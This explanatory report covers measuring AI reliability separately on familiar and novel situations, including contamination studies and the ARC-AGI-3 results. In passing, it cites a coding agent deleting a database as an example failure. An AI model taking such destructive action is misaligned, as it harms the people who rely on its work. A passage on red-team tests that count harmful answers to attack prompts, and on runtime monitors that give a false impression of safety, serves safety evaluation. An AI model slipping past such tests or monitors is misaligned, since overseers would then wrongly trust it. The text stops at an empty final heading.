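# Measuring AI performance separately on familiar and novel situations

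## Why one average can hide failures, and what novelty is measured against

AI developers and outside testers usually report a system's reliability as one number, such as the share of test questions it answered correctly or its errors per thousand uses. That number is an average over every situation in the test, including some that closely resemble the system's training material and others that hardly resemble it at all. A system that almost never fails on familiar material may fail often on unfamiliar material. Evaluators who want to see this difference sort the test situations into familiar and novel by a stated rule, then publish a result for each group, either alongside the average or instead of it. In this report, "separate reporting" refers to this practice.

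A "situation" here can be an exam question, a message to a chatbot, a day's weather or a mile of road. It is familiar if it resembles some reference material, by a stated measure, and novel if it does not. The reference material may be the system's training examples or situations in which people have already tested or used it. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail, so it depends on what counts as an opportunity. For example, a chatbot that fails on one prompt in a thousand fails in a larger share of conversations, because a conversation usually contains several prompts.

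### The arithmetic of a mixture

Let *w* be the share of situations that are novel, *f* the failure rate on familiar situations and *n* the failure rate on novel ones. The overall failure rate is then

(1 − *w*) · *f* + *w* · *n*

Suppose that 2% of situations are novel, and that the system fails on 0.1% of familiar situations and 5% of novel ones. In 100,000 uses, the 98,000 familiar situations produce 98 failures and the 2,000 novel situations produce 100. The overall failure rate is about 0.2%, which looks respectable, but about half of the failures come from the 2% of uses that are novel. If the novel share rises to 10%, as it might when the developer opens the system to customers in a new country, familiar situations produce 90 failures and novel ones produce 500. The overall rate roughly triples to 0.59%, even though the system hasn't changed.

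The same formula can be written as *f* + *w* · (*n* − *f*). The difference *n* − *f* is the familiar–novel gap, here 4.9 percentage points, and it determines how fast the average worsens as novel situations become more common. A second system that fails on 0.198% of both familiar and novel situations would have the same average as the first at a novel share of 2%, so a buyer who sees only those averages cannot tell the systems apart. At a novel share of 10%, the second system's average would still be 0.198%, while the first system's would be higher.

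Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, derive the formula for accuracy instead of failures. They call a kind of situation "supported" if the training sample contains at least some minimum number of examples of it, and "blind" otherwise. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two groups, weighted by each group's share of real use. This follows from the law of total probability, so it holds for any predictor. They interpret the formula as an upper limit on overall accuracy. If a fifth of real use falls on blind situations and the system is right no more than half the time there, its overall accuracy cannot exceed 90%, even if it is always right on the rest.

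To use the formula, someone has to estimate *w*. One classic method is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The chance that the next item is of a kind not yet seen is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the sample size. If 1,000 requests to a chatbot include 30 kinds of request that each appeared exactly once, the chance that the next request is of a new kind is about 3%.

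The share of a system's work that counts as novel depends heavily on how finely the evaluator divides the kinds, and also on the amount of data. Pal and colleagues sorted recordings from people wearing motion sensors. Sorting by activity alone gave 14 kinds, adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement as well gave 78. The blind share rose as the division became finer. With a still finer division, about 95% of real use fell on kinds with fewer than five examples. They found the same 95% in a set of 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, but that figure reflects the sample size at least as much as anything about hospitals, since 275 admissions can supply five examples each for at most 55 codes.

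### What a clean record can establish

Safety testers often observe no failures, but the true failure rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *N* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*N*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*N*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So zero failures in *N* trials gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*N* on the true rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications in their series of keyhole operations. They credited the formula to Hanley and gave it for samples above 30.

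In the worked example, the rule lets a tester who runs 100,000 randomly chosen trials without a failure bound the overall failure rate at 0.003%. The rule also holds within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials broken down by age and gender, so the tester can apply it to the 2,000 novel trials alone. That gives a bound of 0.15%, which is fifty times looser. Tightening it to 0.003% by random sampling would take five million trials, nearly all of them on familiar situations. Deliberately seeking out novel situations would take far fewer trials.

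The overall bound of 0.003% also holds only for the tested mixture of familiar and novel situations. If novel situations rose to 10% of use and the system failed on 0.15% of them, those failures alone would make the overall rate at least 0.015%, five times the bound. This would still be consistent with all 100,000 results.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same statistics to AI safety tests, in which testers send a model harmful requests and count the harmful answers. A clean result, meaning no harmful answers, on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set, bounds the harm rate at 0.57%; a clean result on 2,100 prompts bounds it at 0.14%. Kaur's conclusion is more favourable to such tests than one might expect, since 299 clean trials are enough to keep the chance of wrongly passing a model with a 1% harm rate below one in twenty. The tests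 are weaker for rare harms. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520 AdvBench prompts.

Two assumptions sit under the 3/*N* rule, and tests on novel situations strain both. The trials have to be independent. Test writers often produce prompts by varying a small number of templates, and a model that resists one variation will tend to resist its siblings. The usual correction divides *N* by 1 + (*m* − 1) · *ρ*, where *m* is the number of variations per template and *ρ* the correlation among them. If the 2,000 novel trials were really 80 templates with 25 variations each, and the correlation were 0.1, they would carry the information of about 590 independent trials, and the bound would loosen from 0.15% to roughly 0.5%. (Kaur warns that putting the corrected number into the rule is only a first approximation.)

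The trials also have to come from the same range of situations as the intended use. Kaur points out that all of a system's failures could lie in situations that the test almost never includes but users encounter all the time. Without a justified assumption linking the two ranges, a test with no failures in one puts no upper limit on failures in the other.

### Novel compared with what

Novelty is relative. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an average daily temperature below freezing, which would be an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but is ordinary in Antarctica. Calling an AI system's situation novel likewise means little without naming the record it departs from. Four such records are in common use.

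Machine-learning researchers mostly measure novelty against the **training data**. The training distribution is the range of examples a system learns from, together with how often each kind occurs. Data from a different range is out-of-distribution. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the term for a mismatch between the conditions of training and those of evaluation or deployment, and adds that the term doesn't specify what changed. For an agent that learns by trial and error, it could be the starting position, the sensors, the way the surroundings respond to actions, or the reward. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, think this vagueness is harmful because researchers may believe they have made progress on out-of-distribution data in general when the progress holds only in limited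 cases. They separate four types (transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions) and ask researchers to state which shift they studied.

Novelty can be measured against **what the developer foresaw**. Engineers of assisted and automated driving do this through the standard ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise although no component has broken, for example because a car's software can't handle some traffic scene. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the standard classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not, and that the goal is to shrink the set that is both unknown and hazardous. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly, while for unknown scenarios they must show by statistical testing that the risk is low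 enough. The standard also requires monitoring after release. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that this can include checking whether the estimate of remaining risk made at release was accurate.

The developer's foresight and the training data can come apart. A scene may sit in the training data without any engineer having thought about it, and an engineer may foresee a scene for which no data exists. (François Chollet's notion of developer-aware generalisation combines the two, since it requires a situation to be new to both the system and its developer.)

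**Earlier tests.** Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, study the failures that remain after a developer has fixed those found in testing, such as a coding agent deleting a database. The failure must be new, but the situation that led to it may be entirely ordinary. They define a function, *unseen*, that compares each failure with the history of past failures and returns 1 if it is of a new kind. Developers can base the comparison on a fixed list of failure types, on whether existing fixes would have caught the failure, or on a measure of similarity. The main condition is that a longer history can never turn a seen failure back into an unseen one.

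For a fixed mixture of tasks, the probability that the next trial shows an unseen failure can only fall or stay level as testing goes on, but it is hard to know when it has fallen far enough. An ordinary 95% bound is valid for a number of trials chosen in advance. A tester who checks it after every trial and stops at the first acceptable value will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Li and colleagues construct a bound that stays valid under constant checking, so the tester can stop as soon as it drops below a chosen tolerance. On records of real coding-agent sessions, it was tighter than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated checks. The guarantee covers only a stated range of tasks. They extend the method to test tasks drawn from a different range than real use, but the shift between the two must be known.

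**Past deployment.** A company with a log of past conversations or miles driven can compare this week's use with last year's. A type of request may be common in the training data but new to the log because no customer had made it before. The log is the relevant record for judging whether the company's past failure rate will hold next month.

### Novel, rare, difficult and adversarial

People tend to group together situations that are novel, rare, difficult or adversarial. For a machine that reads addresses on parcels, a postcode format introduced after the training data ended is novel. An address that appears only a few times in the training data, such as one in a hamlet of six houses, is rare. A rain-smudged label for the main street of a big city is difficult, even though the machine has learned from thousands of smudged labels. A label that someone has marked so that the machine reads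 a different street is adversarial.

Ruff and colleagues use cats to draw a similar distinction between rare and novel. For a system that knows cats, the LaPerm, an uncommon breed, is an outlier, a breed that did not exist before is a novelty, and a dog is an anomaly. They then drop the distinction because the methods for detecting all three are essentially the same. That is reasonable for detection but less so for evaluation, because a developer can collect more pictures of LaPerms today but not of a breed that does not exist. Rare situations also cause problems when nothing in the world has changed. Pal and colleagues point out that a monitor for shifts in the data may correctly detect none while most of the unreliability comes from valid situations with too few examples. Their minimum number of examples in effect sets the boundary between rare and novel.

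Novel situations can be easier or harder than familiar ones. In *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, Pinto, Renz and colleagues tested game-playing agents by letting them play ordinary rounds of *Angry Birds* and then changing the game without warning. They call a change a hazard if even the best agents score lower after it than a standard agent scored before, a bonus if the best agents can score higher, and neutral if the scores are about equal. One simple measure they discuss divides the agent's score after the change by the sum of that score and the standard agent's score before it, so 0.5 means the two scores are equal. If the standard agent scored 60 and a new agent scores 40 after the change, the measure is 0.4, which looks like a poor reaction to novelty. But if 40 is the highest score any agent could get in the changed game, the new agent reacted perfectly and the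 game got harder. A gap between familiar and novel scores may also be partly due to difficulty, and the evaluator needs a comparison, such as the best achievable score or people's performance on the same items, to find out how much.

Adversarial situations differ because someone chooses them for their effect. Their frequency depends on how many people are attacking and how successful they are, so a random sample of ordinary use does not measure it. Attacks are also not necessarily novel, since a trick that has circulated for years may be familiar to the model. Kaur compared two standard sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The attack prompts resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled the queries, with average similarities of about 0.18 and 0.06. It is unknown whether the sets resemble real attacks, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of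 real attacks to compare them with. The failure rate on such a set therefore cannot be used as *n* in the mixture formula unless the novel situations in question are attacks of that kind.

### A formal account: distance and regret

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021) tried to give the whole subject one vocabulary in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*. A change in the world may not affect the task, or it may matter a great deal but be invisible to the agent. A sensor may also glitch while the world stays the same. To distinguish these cases, they describe a task at three levels.

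The lowest level is the world, a list of all the facts relevant to the task. The agent never has direct access to it. A perceptual operator, meaning the sensors and any processing that comes with them, turns the state of the world into an observation, which usually contains less information. The agent combines the observation with its internal state, moves to a new internal state and chooses an action. The evaluator keeps a record of every state of the world the agent has been through, separate from whatever the agent remembers.

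Novelty at the level of the world depends on a dissimilarity function, *D*, which takes two states and returns a number that is zero or greater. The evaluator compares the new state *w′* with every state *w* in the record *E* and keeps the closest match. The new state is a world novelty if even the closest match is further away than a threshold *δ*:

min over *w* in *E* of *D*(*w*, *w′*) > *δ*

Observation novelty has the same form, with a second function and threshold applied only to what comes through the sensors. Agent novelty, which involves no distance, occurs when the agent cannot match the observation to any of its internal states or enters a state reserved for new observations.

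The three can differ, and the paper names the mismatches. A novelty in the world that leaves no trace in the observations is imperceptible. If the observation looks new but the world is not, as with the sensor glitch, the novelty is faux. If the world or the observation is new but the agent does not register it, the novelty is ignored. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give an everyday example in which a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of the two.

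None of this yet settles whether a novelty matters. For that Boult and colleagues add regret, the loss from the action the agent took minus the loss from the best action available. With *ℓ* for the loss, *x* for the observation, *a* for the agent's action and *a\** for the best one,

*R*(*x*, *a*) = *ℓ*(*x*, *a*) − *ℓ*(*x*, *a\**)

Regret also has three versions, for the world, the observations and the agent. World regret takes all the facts into account, so only someone with complete knowledge could compute it exactly. Observation regret compares an action to the best any agent could do with the observed data. If world regret and observation regret differ greatly, the novelty is a nuisance, and the paper advises evaluators to avoid such cases or at least allow for them in scoring. A novelty with almost no regret is called "managed".

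Their worked example is CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The world includes gravity, the masses, the length of the pole, the strength of a push and any sideways force on the cart. The agent observes four numbers: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and turning speed of the pole. It fails when the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart strays too far. The agent chooses each push by simulating both options with the original world's constants, which it never updates.

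To measure how different two worlds are, the evaluator starts both from the same observed state, applies the same push, runs each world's physics for one step and compares the results. The squared difference, averaged over many states, is in effect the agent's prediction error. A different starting angle for the pole does not count as novel on this measure, because the physics is the same.

Boult and colleagues then changed one constant at a time. When they altered the strength of the push, the dissimilarity rose and the agent's predictions were wrong at every step, but its performance hardly changed. This is probably because the agent chooses only a direction, and a somewhat stronger push to the left is still correct when the pole falls left. When they added a constant sideways force to the cart, the dissimilarity also rose, but the pole fell more often because the force changes which direction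 is correct. Both changes are novelties by dissimilarity alone, but they differ in regret, so the altered push is a managed novelty and the sideways force is not.

The example also shows how regret differs from failure. Once the sideways force is stronger than the push, the pole will fall whatever the agent does. The failure rate is then as bad as it can be, but regret gives an evaluator little information because even the best action fails. The failure rate is the relevant figure for deciding whether to rely on the system, while regret is more useful for deciding whether further training could help.

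The framework does not specify the dissimilarity function or the threshold. Boult and colleagues say that each choice produces a different theory of novelty, and that there are infinitely many for any task. They also caution against deciding too confidently in advance what matters to a task. Regret can be scored only afterwards, so a tester cannot use it to decide beforehand which novel situations to look for. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* reaches a compatible view from experiments with runtime monitors, components that try to catch a system's unsafe outputs. Monitors that were good at spotting unusual inputs could give a false impression of safety, because an unusual input is not the same as a wrong output.

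The failure rate for novel situations depends on the threshold for counting a situation as novel. In the worked example, 2,000 novel situations produced 100 failures, a rate of 5%. Suppose the evaluator loosens the definition so that 2,000 more situations count as novel, and the system fails on these at the familiar rate of 0.1%. The novel group now has 102 failures in 4,000 situations, so its failure rate drops to about 2.6%, even though the system and its overall average haven't changed. A published rate for novel situations is therefore hard to interpret without the rule used to classify them. This is one argument for proposals that developers release results item by item, so that other people can apply a different threshold.

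### Where evaluators draw the line

Few evaluators write down a dissimilarity function. Most use one of five methods, depending on what they can measure in their field.

The simplest way to measure novelty is by date. A model's training data ends at a cutoff, so a test made from later material cannot have been in it. This is a stronger safeguard than an ordinary held-out test, whose items the developer kept out of training but which may still closely resemble training items. It also gives some protection against contamination, which is the presence of test items, or equivalent ones, in the training data. But a date shows only that the text is new, and an exam question written last week can be an old question with the names changed.

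A second method is to write new problems for the test, or rewrite existing ones, and keep them private. These problems are only as novel as their writers can make them, and writers who learned from the same textbooks as everyone else may reproduce familiar problems without noticing.

Measuring novelty by similarity to the training data comes closest to the formal definition. The evaluator finds the nearest training example to each test item and sorts the items by distance. This requires access to the training data, which many developers do not give. It also requires a distance measure that reflects the differences that matter. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a white cat that is closer, pixel by pixel, to a certain dog than to other cats.

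Evaluators can also define novelty by category, listing the kinds of situation that training or earlier tests covered and treating every other kind as novel. This method depends on knowing what the categories contain. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a benchmark for sorting scanned documents by type. Other researchers had used receipts and business cards as documents from outside its categories, but the audit found receipts in the category "budget" and business cards in the category "resume". The benchmark's makers had never published definitions of the categories, so those researchers had no way of knowing that some of the documents they treated as novel were familiar.

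When a situation is described by a measured quantity, such as temperature or wind speed, an evaluator can judge novelty by how far the value goes beyond past records. A day four degrees hotter than any in the training data is more novel than a day two degrees hotter, whereas the other methods often classify a situation only as novel or not. This method detects novelty only in the quantity chosen, so it can miss an unprecedented month of weather if each day falls within the past range.

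## Tests made of rewritten, recent or invented problems

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from text on much of the public web, so their training data may include questions from public tests. This problem, called contamination, is a constant worry because a high score may reflect ability, memory or both. To tell these apart, evaluators have written new questions that match public tests in style and difficulty, compared scores on questions published before and after a model's training cutoff, and invented new kinds of tasks.

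### Rewriting a school maths test

GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, is a set of about 8,500 school maths word problems that each take a few steps of basic arithmetic. By mid-2024 the best models were answering more than 95% of its test questions correctly. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) investigates how much of this came from exposure to the test. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, paid people to write a similar set, GSM1k, and kept it private. The GSM8K problems serve as the familiar situations and the GSM1k problems as the novel ones.

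The comparison is only fair if the two sets are equally hard. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of solution steps and wrote a new problem of the same length, without help from a language model. A second person then solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 survived this step and a final audit. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers, which can lead language models to make mistakes, so the team dropped more problems until the answer sizes matched, leaving 1,205.

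Zhang and colleagues then checked how closely GSM1k matched GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two older models that could not have trained on GSM8K also scored about the same on both sets, but this is weak evidence because one of them, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set.

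The table gives the share of wrong answers for some of the models they tested.

| Model | Wrong on GSM8K | Wrong on GSM1k | Familiar–novel gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 56.3% | 64.3% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 17.4% | 24.6% | 7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 43.4% | 49.6% | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.8% | 31.0% | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 6.9% | 7.1% | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 14.7% | 14.6% | −0.1 |
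| Claude 3 Opus | 19.8% | 17.6% | −2.2 |

Chance alone can produce a difference of about three points for a model that gets 80% right, because each set has only a little more than 1,200 problems. The last three gaps are therefore indistinguishable from zero, while the largest are well outside that range. The large gaps look bigger when measured as error rates. When Math-Shepherd's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 75.4%, its error rate rose by about two-fifths. But the models with large gaps had not simply memorised answers. Phi-2, a small model, still solved half of the new problems.

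Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for why the strongest models' scores barely dropped. Their developers may have been more careful to keep test questions out of the training data, or the models may have become good enough at arithmetic problems that having seen some of them made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for its largest model alone. This is thin evidence. Still, a model that can solve the problems anyway will show no gap even if every one of them was in its training data, so a zero gap can't establish that a test is uncontaminated.

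A large gap does not necessarily mean that a model memorised the test questions. A language model assigns a probability to any text, usually a higher one to text it trained on. Zhang and colleagues compared the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions with the size of its gap. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship was loose, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned the questions a relatively low probability. The Llemma models assigned them a high probability and had almost no gap, even though their published training data contains a few GSM8K questions.

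A developer can also fit a model to a test without training on it, for example by collecting similar problems or by choosing, among several versions of the model, the one with the best GSM8K score. (A more direct check is to search the training data for equivalent questions, which requires a developer that publishes it.)

### Comparing problems from before and after the cutoff

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, used new problems that appear every week in programming contests instead of writing their own. They collected 511 problems from contests held on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces between May 2023 and May 2024, and recorded the date of each contest. A problem counts as familiar for a model if it appeared before the model's training cutoff, and as novel if it appeared afterwards. If a developer had not published a cutoff, the researchers used the model's release date.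 Each model wrote ten programs per problem, and its score was the share of programs that passed all the tests.

Some models scored much lower on problems published after their training cutoff. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its models in September 2023. Its 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September. GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff is November 2023, scored lower on LeetCode problems from that month onward. Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, passed 36.5% of the time on problems from before February 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. The monthly figures are rough, because 235 LeetCode problems over a year average fewer than 20 a month.

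The models whose scores dropped on newer LeetCode problems had probably trained on older LeetCode problems but on few or none from AtCoder, where no model's scores changed much over time. Harder LeetCode problems would have lowered every model's scores in the same months, but GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and the Claude 3 models did not drop then. A publication date before the cutoff therefore shows only that a model could have seen a problem. Treating all the older problems as familiar mixes seen with unseen ones, so the gap between familiar and novel problems looks smaller than it would if the familiar set included only problems the model had trained on.

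### Inventing games with hidden rules

Even when maths problems and programming contest problems are new, they are of kinds that developers prepare their models for. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC series of tests, defined generalisation as the ability to handle situations that differ from those already encountered. Under his system-centred definition the situations need only be new to the system, while under the stricter, developer-aware definition they must also be new to its developer. A chess program that plays well from a position it has never reached, because its programmers wrote their knowledge of chess into it, generalises by the first definition but not by the second.

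The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test the stricter kind with small video games that come without instructions. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes how the games work. On each turn the player gets one or more grids of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of available actions, such as moving in a direction, clicking on a cell or undoing a move. The player has to find out what the objects are, what the actions do and what completes a level. In one public game, small patterned tiles show which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. Levels of the same game share basic rules but add new elements, so the player has to remember what it learned earlier and keep learning.

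The score depends on efficiency as well as success. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, ten people play each game for the first time, and the second-best player sets the standard. A model's credit for a completed level is that person's number of actions divided by the model's, squared. If the person needed 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25% and one that needs 100 gets 1%. An unfinished level earns nothing, and later levels count for more. A model that scores below 1% may therefore have completed some levels very slowly.

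People had solved all 135 games at the launch, while the best of the leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.37%. The Decoder also reports a test that illustrates Chollet's distinction. Using hand-built tools and strategies, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that the people who built them knew and 0% on one they did not. The high score therefore partly reflected the builders' knowledge of the game.

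A harness is the software around a model that determines what tools the model has and what it remembers from one step to the next. The harness mattered a great deal even when it contained no knowledge of the games. The table shows how the scores changed during 2026.

| Month | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
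| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the 100% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), quotes ARC Prize's 70.3% for the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup keeps the model's reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. OpenAI ran the 38.3% test itself, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains. The headline of OpenAI's account mentions a tripling, but a rise from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold, so the two figures may not cover the same games.

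Chollet accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer, but rejects harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. By that rule, the 100% is a legitimate result. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 30 points lower on the same kind of unfamiliar games when it could not keep its reasoning, which shows how much of a failure rate on novel situations can come from something other than novelty.

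The scoring rules have also changed slightly. *VISTA* (2026) describes a version in which a level can earn up to 115% if the model uses fewer actions than the human standard, though a game's total cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. This change is far too small to explain the rise. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

### How long a test stays novel

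Scores rose much more slowly on the original ARC test, a set of still puzzles, than on its successors. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that they stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024. On ARC-AGI-2, the winning score in ARC Prize's competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026 (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months.

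ARC Prize doesn't publish the games it uses for official scores, so they were probably new to the models in November. But they were no longer new to the developers in Chollet's sense, because every AI company had been able to study the 25 public games since March and train models on similar ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Claude Opus 5 was developed after the format became public. ARC Prize attributed the model's lead to better reasoning.

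On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this fits training on games of the same genre, although results on Witness can't show what Anthropic trained on. Such training is compatible with a general improvement, since practice on many rule-discovery games could make a model better at discovering rules in general, and better still at discovering common ones.

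Results for smaller models also suggest that skill at one invented format carries over poorly to the next. In ARC Prize's table, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% and 2.55%. A new format can therefore expose weaknesses that new puzzles in the old format would miss, but only until developers adapt to it.

Many evaluators keep their questions private to slow this down. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined whether keeping questions private helps. They studied 60 text benchmarks and called a benchmark saturated if it could no longer separate the best models. They measured saturation with the index exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the difference between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that difference. The index is 1 when the two scores are equal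 and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

The saturation index uses a standard error computed as if a test had only the square root of its actual number of questions, so that very large tests do not dominate. On a test of 1,200 questions, top scores ranging from 92% to 95% give an index of about 0.77, which counts as high saturation.

Nearly half of the benchmarks, 29 of 60, had high or very high saturation. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less so, though the simple trend with age was not statistically significant. Public and private benchmarks did not differ in saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues advise test makers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If private benchmarks saturated at half the public rate, about one in four, a sample of four would still contain two or more saturated ones about a quarter of the time,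 and would then look no better than the public group. The study therefore does not rule out a benefit from secrecy.

A test can also become saturated without contamination. It stops separating the best models because they have all mastered the skill, and keeping the questions private would not prevent that. In the study, expert-made tests took longer to saturate, and one of them, ARC-AGI, was still unsaturated despite its age. By November 2026, five models in ARC Prize's table had each scored 98.5% on the original version. If those are the top five, that version is completely saturated on Akhtar and colleagues' index.

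### Whether the new problems are simply harder

Models may score lower on new problems because those problems are harder, so researchers have to rule this out before inferring memorisation. GSM1k includes human solving times as a check on difficulty, and in LiveCodeBench the check comes from models whose scores did not drop on the new problems. Many comparisons have no such control.

Jain and colleagues compared scores on HumanEval+, an extended version of a popular public coding test, with scores on their own easy problems. A small DeepSeek model solved 59.8% of the HumanEval+ problems and 26.3% of theirs. The HumanEval+ problems are easier, which could explain the drop by itself. But closed commercial models and base models scored about the same on both sets, and the large drops were mostly among open models that had received further training on narrower data. Difficulty alone would not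 produce that pattern, although a small increase in difficulty may lower the scores of weaker models more.

Part of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 may lie in reading coloured grids. *DiG-bench* (2026) removes the visual part by imitating five of the public games in short strings of text. It also compares runs in which the model is given a game's rules with runs in which it has to discover them. This comparison keeps the puzzle the same and varies only what the player knows, which is about as close as an evaluator can get to measuring how much novelty alone lowers performance. The text versions are crude, because some of the original puzzles depend on spatial layout.

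Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) studied difficulty more generally in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, published in *Nature* in April. Their method, ADeLe, rates every question on 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover areas of knowledge, one measures the volume of a task, and one measures atypicality, or how unusual the question is. The team checked GPT-4o's ratings against those of five people, then had it rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and ran 15 language models on those questions.

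For each scale, they plotted a model's success rate against the level the questions demand, using only questions whose demands on the other scales were no higher. Success falls along an S-shaped curve as the demand rises. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

One of the models, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. It gets 90.5% of GSM8K right, where a typical question demands levels 2, 1 and 0 respectively. It gets 13.3% right on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, where typical questions demand levels around 4 and sometimes 5. These higher demands could explain the drop without memorisation, which someone might otherwise suspect because GSM8K is old and widely copied.

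They do not settle the matter, though, because atypicality is one of the scales and correlates strongly with most of the others in these benchmarks, so unusual questions also tend to be demanding. Separating unusualness from difficulty would take more questions that are unusual but easy, or common but hard. GPT-4o also judges atypicality from the question. Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* describes the scale as how prevalent a task is on the internet, but nobody checked whether the questions were in the models' training data.

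Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to forecast whether a model would get a given question right, and reported the quality of the forecasts separately for familiar and unfamiliar questions. They measured quality as the chance that a randomly chosen question the model got right had been given a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

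The average was 0.84 when the forecaster had learned from other questions on the same tasks, 0.81 when the whole task was new to it, and 0.75 when the whole benchmark was new. Another forecaster, a language model trained directly on the text of the questions, matched it on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and lower still on new benchmarks. Forecasts based on what questions demand therefore seem to work better on new tasks and benchmarks than forecasts learned from the questions' wording.

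In an earlier version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) reported that the forecasts got worse on new benchmarks, especially for models that reason step by step before answering. The measure fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for those models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the rest. They partly attribute this to the benchmarks having too few questions hard enough to make the strongest models fail. This shortage would be a greater problem with the models of late 2026, which are much stronger than any of the 15.

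Microsoft describes the method as about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. That number probably comes from GPT-4o's score of 0.88 on familiar tasks, but the score is a ranking measure and not the percentage of forecasts that were correct. GPT-4o scored 0.85 on new tasks.

### Failures on simple questions

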